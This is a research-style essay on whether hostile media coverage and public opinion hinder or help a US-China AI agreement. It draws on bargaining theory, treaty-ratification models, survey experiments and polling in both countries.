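A third view is that public hostility at home can help a deal, whereas people who think the press constrains officials and people who think it follows them both treat that hostility as an obstacle. One argument for the third view is that a leader who plainly can't win support at home for a concession gets better terms abroad. A separate argument is that a leader with a reputation for toughness can win support for concessions that voters would punish a softer leader for making.

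### Better terms from having less choice

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) used a house sale to explain how weakness can help a negotiator. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he just says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, promising to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than not sell has to accept. The buyer gets his price by giving up his freedom to pay more, which is what Schelling meant by "weakness is often strength".

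Public opinion can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling noticed that governments often prepare for talks with statements "calculated to arouse a public opinion that permits no concessions". If negotiators can arrange for critics to accuse them of appeasement over every small concession, the other side will see that the negotiators can't safely make any. Hostile coverage could get country A better terms in the inspection example in this way.

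The tactic works only if the other side can see the hostility and believes it is real. The public must be able to see the opening offer and the final terms, or it can't punish a retreat, so a government with no public to answer to may press for secret talks. Secrecy would also weaken the tactic in talks on classified subjects, such as weapons-related tests of AI models. The commitment also has to be hard to undo. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, if a government can call off its own newspapers, its rival can ask it to do so.

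Both sides can use the tactic, and Schelling warned that they may then commit to incompatible positions and reach a stalemate. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, noted that formal studies of the idea had generally assumed that domestic opinion constrained only one negotiator. Those studies are a poor match for talks between two countries that both have hostile newspapers.

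Humphreys reached a narrower conclusion than Schelling, that dissent at home helps a negotiator on matters where the two negotiators disagree, while unity helps on matters where they agree. Washington and Beijing presumably both want to hear quickly about an AI system that has escaped its developers, so domestic critics of an incident hotline would only make it harder to agree on one. Critics might be more useful in negotiations over who may inspect whose data centres.

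### A rival that fears the next government

Hostile opinion can also give a negotiator leverage through elections. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* (Clare, 2014) studies leaders who favour compromise (doves) and whose domestic opponents favour confrontation (hawks). A rival would rather deal with the dove than with the hawk, who may take over if the dove goes home with nothing. The rival therefore concedes more to keep the dove in office, and Clare's empirical results support this.

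The dovish leader Clare describes needs an opposition that might win, but not a legislature with a veto. That opposition must also want something different from what the leader wants. Since both American parties talk of a race with China, Beijing may see little reason to make concessions to keep either in power.

Voters can also win better terms by replacing the leader who signed a deal. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, modelled a foreign government that can demand either one third or two thirds of everything it wants. A dovish leader would accept either demand, but a hawk would accept only the smaller one. If a dove signs the larger concession and then loses the election, the incoming hawk can credibly threaten to walk out, and the foreign government, which prefers any deal to none, has to accept a smaller concession.

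Some voters reward a leader for a good deal she has already made, while others consider who would get better terms after the election. Once a hawk has signed the deal with smaller concessions, the second group has no reason to prefer her on this issue, because a dove would keep the same agreement. The hawk may therefore refuse a good deal before the election, or even sign one with larger concessions and campaign on renegotiating it. In such cases hawks make larger concessions than doves, contrary to what people usually expect.

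The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 shows another risk. Donald Trump campaigned against its terms and withdrew the United States in 2018, promising a more comprehensive deal. Melnick and Smith argue that the withdrawal strengthened Iran's hardliners, who won the presidency in 2021. American hostility to the agreement strengthened the threat to leave, but carrying out that threat left the United States facing a tougher Iranian government.

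### Why voters trust a hawk who makes peace

Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, visited China in 1972 and gained support at home. The idea that only someone like Nixon could have done it is known as the hawk's advantage. Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested it with survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. In one experiment, which Mattes and Weeks (2018) described for general readers, a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027 during a tense dispute with China over the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied whether Richards was described as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents then read that he had removed troops and cancelled military exercises, and the rest that he had left things as they were.

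Conciliation raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. Respondents then learned whether China had responded with friendship or taken advantage. If China took advantage, they punished both kinds of president, but the dove more. If China was friendly, they rewarded the hawk but still punished the dove. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk chose it, and more inclined to see that hawk as a moderate.

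This experiment is unusually relevant to an AI agreement with China because of its rival and date, but it tested a one-sided policy. Richards withdrew troops without getting a promise in return, whereas a treaty would also bind China, which might shrink the penalty for a dove. Respondents also didn't hear from the president's critics. In real politics, voters would hear a hawk accused of betrayal for a conciliatory move, sometimes by the hawk's own side.

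A hawk's advantage at home may be partly offset by distrust abroad. In April and May 2021 the same two researchers ran a pair of experiments on 4,575 American adults. This time a hypothetical Russian president closed Arctic bases, and respondents decided whether the United States should close some of its own. When the United States had the stronger position in the region and Russia closed one of its seven bases, about 30 percent wanted to reciprocate if the Russian president was a hawk, and the share was 16 points higher if he was a dove. Respondents were also 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. The researchers had expected the gap to narrow if Russia closed five bases instead of one, but it didn't narrow significantly.

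When Russia was stronger and closed one of nine bases, about 17 percent of respondents wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was a hawk, and under three points more did for a dove. When it closed seven of the nine, which reversed the local balance of power, 44 percent did, and the dove's advantage was six points. The respondents were Americans judging a Russian leader, and Chinese officials might judge an American president differently. But if they are similarly suspicious of hawks, the president best placed to win American support for an AI agreement may be the one they are least inclined to believe.

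A leader is also unlikely to benefit fully from both the hawk's advantage and the one Schelling describes. A hawk whose voters will accept almost any agreement he recommends can't plausibly tell foreign negotiators that public hostility has tied his hands. That claim becomes weaker as his reputation gives him more freedom at home.

### What a signature proves

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, built a mathematical model of arms control treaties that explains why a hawk's signature is more persuasive and what a dove can do about it. It has three main characters: a president, the senator whose vote decides ratification, and a defence specialist in the legislature who may endorse the treaty. Each of them values military effort by the formula

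(1 − m) + g·m/(m + f)

where m is the share of resources that their own country spends on its military and f is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for other uses. The fraction m/(m + f) is the country's portion of whatever the two are contesting, and g measures how much the person cares about that, so a higher g means a more hawkish person.

Another unit of military effort costs 1 and brings a benefit of g·f/(m + f)². A person prefers the level of effort at which the two are equal, m = √(g·f) − f. The model assumes that people want to spend less when the rival spends less, which requires g to be more than four times f.

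Suppose the country spends 0.21 and its rival 0.09. A hawk with g = 1 prefers √0.09 − 0.09 = 0.21, the current level. A dove with g = 0.64 prefers 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15, so it wants a cut even though the rival hasn't made one. If the rival did cut to 0.04, the hawk would also want a cut, to 0.16.

Now suppose a treaty commits the country to 0.15 and the rival to 0.04. The president and the specialist know whether the rival will comply or secretly stay at 0.09, but the other senators don't. Putting the numbers into the formula gives each president's satisfaction.

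| President | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 1) | 1.490 | 1.639 | 1.475 |
| Dove (g = 0.64) | 1.238 | 1.355 | 1.250 |

The hawk gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, so when a hawk signs, the Senate can infer what is in the intelligence reports. The dove gains whether or not the rival complies, so the Senate learns nothing about the rival from her signature, even if she is honest and the rival will comply.

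Senators may approve the treaty even if they doubt the rival will comply. A senator who shares the hawk's g of 1 gains about 0.15 if the rival complies and loses only 0.015 if it cheats, so even a one-in-ten chance of compliance is enough for a yes vote. But Kreps and colleagues add a political reward for denying the other party's president a victory. If that reward is worth 0.1 to the senator, the chance of compliance must be about 70 percent. They note that partisanship and hawkishness have the same effect on votes in the model and are hard to tell apart in practice.

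Hostile coverage could plausibly matter here, though Kreps and colleagues leave newspapers out. Stories about a rival's cheating would lower senators' confidence that it will comply, and stories that call a deal shameful would raise the political reward for voting no. The stories about cheating should hurt a dove's treaty far more than a hawk's, because a hawk's signature reassures senators about compliance. The effect may be modest, though, since in December 2010, just before the Senate voted on the New START treaty with Russia, 83 percent of Americans told Pew that they had heard little or nothing about it.

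In the model, the most hawkish presidents won't make even the smallest cut that the foreign state would accept. Moderate hawks, who will make limited cuts if the rival can be trusted, are the ones who benefit from a tough reputation. In *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) doubted that Trump was moderate enough to make the concessions that a deal with North Korea would need. Mattes and Weeks, writing at the same time, thought that his reputation might help him win support for one at home. Both could be right, since a president might be able to win support for a deal but be unwilling to make the concessions needed to reach it.

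### The price of a dove's treaty

A dovish president can make a treaty more credible by getting a senator who specialises in defence to endorse it. This senator has the president's information and is hawkish enough never to endorse a treaty that the rival will break, so other senators can infer from the endorsement, but not from the president's signature, that the rival will comply. But defence specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and may oppose a treaty that the deciding senator would accept.

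The president could then propose shallower cuts or risk a vote without the endorsement. If the president risks the vote, the senators must sometimes reject good treaties, because if they always approved, a dovish president could send them the same treaty knowing that the rival would cheat.

Kreps and colleagues show that the president can also buy the endorsement. If the specialist has a g of 1 and values a defeat for the president at 0.2, she needs a satisfaction of 1.69 to support the treaty. The treaty gives her 1.639 if the rival complies, so she will endorse it for a payment of about 0.05. If the rival is going to cheat, the treaty gives her only 1.475, and she needs about 0.215. Other senators can see what she received, so they can infer from a small payment that the rival will comply, even though everyone knows that the president bought her support. A dovish president gains about 0.117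 from a treaty that the rival honours, which is enough to justify the smaller payment, but only 0.012 if the rival cheats, which is far too little to justify the larger one.

The ratification premium is what a leader must concede on other matters at home to get an agreement approved. Kreps and colleagues expect it usually to be military spending that the treaty doesn't limit, because a favour unrelated to defence would make the specialist's judgement look corrupt. Barack Obama, for instance, promised billions of dollars for nuclear modernisation to get New START through the Senate. On this account, a dove can make peace with a rival but must concede more at home than a hawk would.

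A president might instead do as Schelling suggested and point to the hostile senators when asking the foreign government for better terms. Kreps and colleagues argue that this can't replace all of the bargaining at home, because the specialist can't credibly promise not to ask for more once the president has signed.

The premium could be a problem for an AI agreement. A president who signed a cap on training runs might win over sceptics with more money for military AI or chip factories. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the extra defence spending that American presidents offered during ratification debates. But computing power is easier to redirect than a missile silo, and a rival could reasonably ask whether a growing stock of exempt chips made the cap meaningless. The model can't settle this because the foreign government in it is passive. If the rival insisted on limiting the activities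 that the treaty left out, the dove might have nothing left to offer sceptics.

Political polarisation raises the premium, especially for Democratic presidents, and can push it so high that a president avoids the Senate. Obama did this with the Iran agreement, and his successor could then leave it without a vote. An AI agreement made the same way would be just as easy to abandon.

### Autocratic doves

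The research on the hawk's advantage mostly concerns leaders who face elections, but in many rivalries, including the one between the United States and China, at least one leader doesn't. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the advantage reverses in autocracies. Hawks are better at persuading the public that peace is wise, while doves are more eager to make it. In a democracy, persuading the public is essential, so hawks do better. An autocrat doesn't need voters' trust, so a dovish one can act on his preferences and sideline hardliners. Some autocrats answer to a party elite or a group of generals, but Goldfien says these people usually know a lot about foreign affairs, so they can judge whether a deal is sound without a hawk's endorsement.

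On this theory the best pairing is a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove. Each also has reason to like the other, because the autocrat knows that the hawk can get his country to accept a deal, and the democrat finds the dove's sincerity easier to defend at home. When Mao told Nixon that he liked rightists, Nixon replied that in America "those on the right can do what those on the left talk about".

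Goldfien examines two such pairs, Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat. He chose them because they differ in other ways that might explain peace. Egypt and Israel shared a border and had a major territorial dispute, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not. Gorbachev answered to a party elite, while Sadat had far more personal control. In both cases, Goldfien finds that the hawk's reputation helped at home and that the dove had room to make bold moves.

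But both cases had the favoured pairing and both succeeded, so they illustrate how it can work but aren't evidence that other pairings do worse. The theory is also about improving relations in general, whereas an AI agreement could be much narrower. A Chinese leader might be confrontational over Taiwan but eager to prevent AI accidents, and it isn't clear whether an American negotiator should expect him to behave as a hawk or a dove.

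### Where the three views disagree

Evidence on four questions could help to separate the three views of hostile coverage, because they lead to different expectations about each.

These views lead to different predictions about how hostile framing affects what the public will accept. If coverage narrows negotiators' room, readers of hostile stories should accept fewer agreements, and the effect should last long enough to worry a politician. If the press mostly follows officials, endorsements from trusted politicians should matter more than the tone of an article. Schelling's tactic also requires public hostility to be genuine. The hawk's advantage implies that the same article will do less damage when a hawk proposes the deal.

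Ó hÉigeartaigh's fear of a race that people talk themselves into suggests that a government that directs its press might become bound by its own coverage, if anger at the rival outlasts the campaign that stirred it up. Someone who thinks the press serves those in power would expect the government to be able to change the coverage when it wants to. Schelling's argument implies that this control would weaken the government's bargaining position, because a rival won't make concessions to a public mood that the other government can change at will. Goldfien would expect the public's mood to matter little to an autocrat, whether or not the government can change it.

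The three views imply different things about past negotiations. If hostile coverage constrains officials, they should have dropped terms, including some they wanted to keep, or lost votes because of it. If the press follows officials, coverage should have turned hostile after they did, and disputes over verification and relative power should explain the outcome. If hostility helps, the side with the angrier public should have won better terms, and doves should have completed deals by making concessions to opponents at home.

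If hostile coverage misleads the public, a joint finding by Chinese and American scientists might correct the false impression. If journalists and voters follow politicians, the scientists would have to convince officials first. In the ratification model, an endorsement is informative only when it comes from someone who would have refused to endorse a bad deal. A warning from a researcher known to be suspicious of China might therefore persuade the Senate more than a hundred signatures from scientists who have always wanted a treaty.

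## Whether hostile framing changes what the public will accept

Hostile coverage can make a deal riskier at home only if there is a lot of it and it changes people's minds. Researchers have studied the tone of AI news in some detail but know much less about how that news treats China.

### How gloomy AI news is, and about what

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) analysed 12,924 English-language articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000 came from the same keyword search but were about other topics, and served as a comparison. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, summarised each article's "moral", the lesson a reader might draw from it, in one sentence and then in two or three keywords. They also rated each article as negative, neutral or positive. Human raters checked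 a sample of 100 AI articles and judged 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant.

North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, meaning one about risk, harm, ethics or regulation. But the North American press was more negative in general. About 33 percent of its AI articles were negative, compared with 41 percent of its comparison articles on other subjects. In the other regions, 13 to 15 percent of AI articles were negative. Once Piper and Pearman accounted for general negativity, the gap in cautionary morals fell to 5.0 points.

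That adjustment may go too far by removing some real concern about AI, since an article that warns of harm from AI is likely to count as negative because of the warning. Still, the comparison articles make it hard to argue that American editors are especially hostile to AI.

Piper and Pearman also measured caution about AI rather than hostility to China. A story about a chatbot harming teenagers has a cautionary moral, while a column urging Washington to beat Beijing might count as a story about progress. The keywords are only weak evidence of race framing. "Cooperation" and "collaboration" were rarer in North American articles than elsewhere, as critics of the race story would expect, but so was "competitiveness", which may have referred to companies as often as countries.

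The data also end on 9 September 2024, before the White House's AI Action Plan and the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody seems to have published a count on this scale of how often AI stories present China as an enemy or a deal as surrender. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which only about eight (3.2 percent) analysed news media. Claims that American coverage of Chinese AI is hostile therefore rest mostly on examples, and people tend to remember the most striking ones.

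### Experiments on race messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the best-known experiment on the AI race and public opinion in 2019, before ChatGPT. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the design. Americans read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the US and China. Some then read one of three news articles, chosen at random. In one, a senior National Security Council official said that the US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third included the same warning and a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

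Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened the race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". On average they weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was -0.05, so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation.

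The nationalist article had little effect on agreement with military investment or support for cooperation. Only the Musk article clearly changed opinion. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, but it did not measurably raise support for cooperation. These results don't establish that hostile framing is harmless, because every respondent, including those who read no article, had just learned that an arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe compared the race frame with and without an added quotation, so their experiment can't measure the effect of the race frame itself.

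Few newer experiments vary the threat from China and then measure support for an AI agreement. The closest is an informal one described in a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*. Participants imagined that a Chinese AI system had begun rapidly improving itself, that Beijing was about to give it control of China's military, and that their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. The scenario may have made participants more favourable to cooperation. Conservatives were much readier than liberals to authorise the strike, but the two groups' views on cooperation did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a forum post and an extreme scenario, but it justifies a proper study.

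Related experiments find that framing can change support for rules on AI. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Frightening messages about China might have similar effects, though they appeal to different motives.

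Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested political messages that summer and gives some idea of what persuades sceptics. The first round used warnings of catastrophe from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. By the second round the full story of the Hugging Face break-in had come out, and the testers replaced the three men's warnings with a plain account of it. They report a "sizable persuasive effect". Conservatives may not have trusted the three men, which would fit the view that voters take their cues from people they trust. But the testers changed the script between rounds instead of assigning scripts at random, and participants in the second round may already have heard about the break-in on the news.

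A better experiment would show people one of several articles, hostile to China, hostile to the deal, or neutral, and then ask all of them about the same agreement. It would also vary who proposed the agreement, since American respondents in the experiments by Mattes and Weeks forgave conciliation more readily in a hawk. It would need to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point change in support, starting from 50 percent, researchers need about 1,570 people for each version of the article:

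n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly divided. With only a few hundred people per article, a finding of no effect would be very weak evidence that there is none.

### Why survey effects shrink in real life

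Even a large effect in such an experiment would probably exaggerate what a newspaper can do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared survey experiments with everyday use, testing chatbots instead of articles. In a survey, 1,406 people had one conversation with an AI assistant that openly argued against their position. Their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of public opinion past about 14 percent of the public. In another survey test, on universal basic income, two commercial models shifted views by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. But when chatbots worked political arguments into people's ordinary use over eight weeks, views barely changed.

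Part of the difference may come from the method, because a hidden argument in a chat about something else is weaker than an open debate. The rest comes from survey conditions that differ from ordinary life. Survey participants have to read a message that newspaper readers could skip. They usually hear only one side, but a treaty's supporters would answer its critics. Researchers also tend to ask for opinions within minutes, while a senator cares about opinion on the day of the vote.

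Suppose an article cuts support for an inspection treaty by 10 points among people who read it in a survey. If 30 percent of voters see it in real life, a rebuttal cancels half of the effect, and half of the remainder fades before the vote, national support falls by

10 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 points.

These fractions are invented, but even generous ones shrink the effect a great deal. The last fraction may be too low for opinion columns. GovAI recommends testing op-eds in future and cites a 2018 study by Alexander Coppock and colleagues, which reported long-lasting effects on readers' opinions.

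Some researchers include the counter-arguments that single-article tests leave out. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, for example, gives survey respondents a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides, all checked by experts from each side, before asking what they think. Its surveys are a better guide to opinion after a long public debate than a test of one article, though few real debates present both sides so fairly.

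The total effect of hostile coverage could be large even if every experiment found almost nothing. Americans have been hearing about an AI race with China since at least 2017, so an experiment measures the effect of one more story on people who have already heard hundreds, and the most persuadable of them may have changed their minds years ago. The total effect is very hard to measure because there is no comparable group of Americans who missed the coverage.

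Comparing countries is a crude way to test whether hostile framing changes what the public will accept. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals that varied at random in features such as whether they put safety or innovation first and whether they were national or international. This let Lundgren and Tallberg estimate how much each feature added to a proposal's appeal. Across all countries, people were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first. The preference for international rules was about a quarter as large.

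People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK favoured international rules. Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Years of press coverage of an AI race in the two rival countries would produce roughly this pattern, but Lundgren and Tallberg offer a simpler explanation, that people in the leading AI powers have more to lose from sharing control. The proposals also didn't name any partner country, so a respondent could have pictured an agreement with a friendly country such as Canada rather than a rival.

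### American opinion in 2026

Hostile coverage hasn't made Americans eager for faster AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

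In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 30 percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted companies to slow down. Another result is less encouraging for an agreement with China. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Some of the 52 percent may have been thinking of the Chinese government.

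Many Americans also think the US is behind China in AI. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 36 percent thought China was ahead and 12 percent thought the US was. Forty-three percent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, and the share was 54 percent among Republicans and 34 percent among Democrats. Since a treaty needs senators from both parties, the 20-point gap may matter more than the overall figure.

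Support for caution depends on how pollsters describe its drawbacks. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll that contrasted careful development with a rapid approach meant to keep the US ahead of countries like China. In April 2026, Change Research put the trade-off more bluntly to registered voters in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. In a September Politico poll, summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

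| Poll | What people were choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Fox News, in Balara, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
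| Politico, in Goddard, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind | Split |

Support seems to drop as questions state the trade-off more explicitly, which is what the race frame's critics would predict. But the polls had different samples and dates, and their wording differs in more than the mention of China. "Careful," for example, is an attractive word, and few people like to call themselves reckless. America's New Majority Project, a Republican-leaning polling group, concluded in 2024 that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support" for limits on AI but that rapid development remained a minority position, and that still looks about right.

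The wording of a poll question can change answers substantially even when it doesn't mention China. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). About 57 percent would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one built without AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent would if the alternative had mandatory safeguards. This 19-point difference is a good reason to distrust any single poll on a hypothetical treaty.

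### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

The questions about falling behind are flawed evidence on agreements because they measure whether Americans would accept limits that China might ignore, whereas an AI agreement would limit China too. A respondent who told Politico's pollsters that falling behind was unacceptable could still support a cap that both countries obeyed. On that reasoning, these polls understate support for a deal. They would overstate it if voters assumed that China would cheat, because voters would then see a joint limit as a unilateral one.

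Distrust is widespread enough to support that assumption. In a November 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 28 percent of Americans called China an enemy, 32 percent called it unfriendly, and only 21 percent called it friendly or an ally (YouGov, *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin*, 2026). For *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li asked people in both countries whom they trusted to govern AI. Each public trusted its own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between.

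People who dislike China often still want to do business with it. In a YouGov survey of May 2026 for American Compass, a conservative think tank, respondents preferred an economic deal with China to further separation by 66 to 12 percent. Even those classed as China hawks preferred a deal, by 55 to 24 percent. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reports another poll from that month, in which seven in ten favoured lower tariffs on China in exchange for more purchases of American farm goods.

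The same proportion wanted to bar American companies from selling sensitive technology to China. Voters could see an AI agreement either as an ordinary trade deal or as a transfer of that technology. They might, for instance, see inspectors in a data centre as a way of handing it over. A hostile article might do the most damage here, by persuading people who like deals in general that this one is more like selling chips than selling soybeans.

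The best data on how fear of China relates to support for shared control come from RAND, an American research organisation. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 and asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common single answer. Among those who chose some form of control, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, even though 72 percent of the sample rated their concern about Chinese leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10.

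The researchers then estimated how each extra point of concern changed the odds of choosing each option over "none of the above". For the US government the coefficient was 0.135, so each point multiplies the odds by about 1.14 (e^0.135). Someone who rates their concern at 10 has about 3.4 times the odds of someone who rates it at 1. For private firms the ratio is about 2.6. For a multinational partnership the coefficient was -0.046, too small to distinguish from zero.

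Worry about China was correlated with a preference for American control, but not with a clear rejection of international control. The correlation doesn't establish whether news coverage caused the worry. Sargent and colleagues found that concern about Chinese leadership did not depend on how familiar people were with AI, which suggests that AI news was not the main cause. They attribute the concern to the wider rivalry between the two countries. If they are right, calmer stories about AI would do little to reduce it while stories about Taiwan, trade and spying stayed the same.

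## Whether a government that directs its press is bound by it

In China the Communist Party directs the main newspapers and broadcasters, so the government produces much of the hostile coverage that might constrain it. Perhaps it can soften the tone whenever it wants a deal, in which case angry articles would be a clue to what officials currently want but wouldn't limit what they can sign. Or perhaps years of nationalist coverage have created readers who will punish the government for backing down, and it can't change their minds in the few weeks before a summit.

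According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, Beijing often stresses that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, even though it has extensive means of controlling opinion. Foreign governments have some reason to discount this claim because, by Schelling's reasoning, appearing constrained at home can strengthen a negotiator's position.

### Anger that is costly to stop

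Schelling's tactic is weak when a government can call off its own newspapers. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, offers a partial answer by studying street protests instead of articles. Protests are dangerous to an authoritarian government and damaging to repress. A government that lets an anti-foreign crowd gather has therefore made it harder for itself to concede, and foreign diplomats can see this. If it keeps the crowd off the streets, they can infer that it would like to settle.

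Online anger may work in a similar way. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, Chubb (2026) reconstructs the 2012 standoff between China and the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. A wave of online nationalism drew attention to China's threats and helped deter the Philippines from resisting when China seized the reef. Chubb argues that when the state visibly manages such anger, it also reassures the other side that a threat is conditional.

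AI safety is a poor subject for this kind of signal because a dispute over how often inspectors may visit a data centre probably would not bring people into the streets the way disputes over islands do.

A harsh editorial is even harder to interpret than a protest, because officials can have several reasons for commissioning it. *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* (Chubb and Wang, 2023) discusses four possible motives for playing up a foreign crisis at home: to mobilise people, threaten a rival, divert attention or calm the public. Hostile words can also accompany a concession. *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson, 2023) concludes from three decades of disputes that China tends to back down amid heavy rhetoric when it risks a major conflict. An American who read the rhetoric as a refusal would have misjudged those cases.

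### What Chinese audiences punish

An "audience cost" is the approval that leaders lose when they back down from a public threat or promise. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) measured it in three surveys of 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015. In the first two, 3,261 people read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. A fifth of them read that China stayed out. The rest read that China threatened to intervene, in some versions by displaying or using force, and then backed down.

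Making a verbal threat and then backing down drew 12 points more disapproval than staying out, although China left the invader alone in both scenarios. The gap was only 5.6 points in the first survey, which had roughly 200 people per scenario, so a gap that size could have arisen by chance. It was 14 points in the second survey, which was about twice as large.

The third survey concerned a promise to join a UN peacekeeping operation. Respondents disliked an empty commitment here too, mainly because they worried about damage to China's international reputation. Such disapproval would make it harder for Beijing to leave an AI agreement it had publicly joined, so a nationalist audience might help enforce a deal as well as obstruct one.

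But the public will forgive some retreats if the government explains them well. In 2015 Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, ran a survey experiment in China on strategies for making concessions in a crisis. The scenario, as the Belfer Center's summary of Quek and Johnston explains, was a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Approval rose above the baseline for making concessions when the leader did any of the following:

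- pledged economic sanctions in place of force
- invoked China's "peaceful identity"
- cited the cost of conflict to China's development
- accepted UN mediation

Approval fell below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks, when the leader backed down under American military threats. In Putnam's terms, American pressure meant to force a concession could shrink the set of deals Beijing can accept.

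Tough talk does not always create an audience cost. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes, one hypothetical and one that reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. Approval of restraint also rose when the government promised future success or recalled past injustice by foreign powers.

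How specific the coverage is therefore seems to matter more than how hostile it is. Beijing could still sign almost any agreement after an editorial accusing Washington of hegemony, but it would find it awkward to break a vow never to admit foreign inspectors.

Trade is a closer parallel to AI than islands are, because taking a hard line causes economic losses. *Harnessing the Masses* (Yue 2021) reports surveys in which over 3,000 Chinese citizens judged hypothetical outcomes of the US-China trade war, in August 2018 and again in January 2019. Standing firm raised approval of the government by improving China's reputation for resolve, but the economic losses offset some of that gain. They offset at most a fifth of it in the first survey and about half in the second, after the trade war had fully escalated. Among people with a friendlier view of the United States, they offset nearly all of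 it.

Yue also collected more than 500,000 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site. As the trade war went on, the posts turned from China's resolute stance towards economic problems and a possible settlement. They differed considerably from official messages, so the state did not fully control the discussion, but in this case the public was moving towards compromise. The public may be open to negotiation even over territory. In China Pulse's *Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors* (2026), a plurality of respondents supported negotiating over a proposal that China back down on claims in the South China Sea if the Philippines reduced its military cooperation with the United States.

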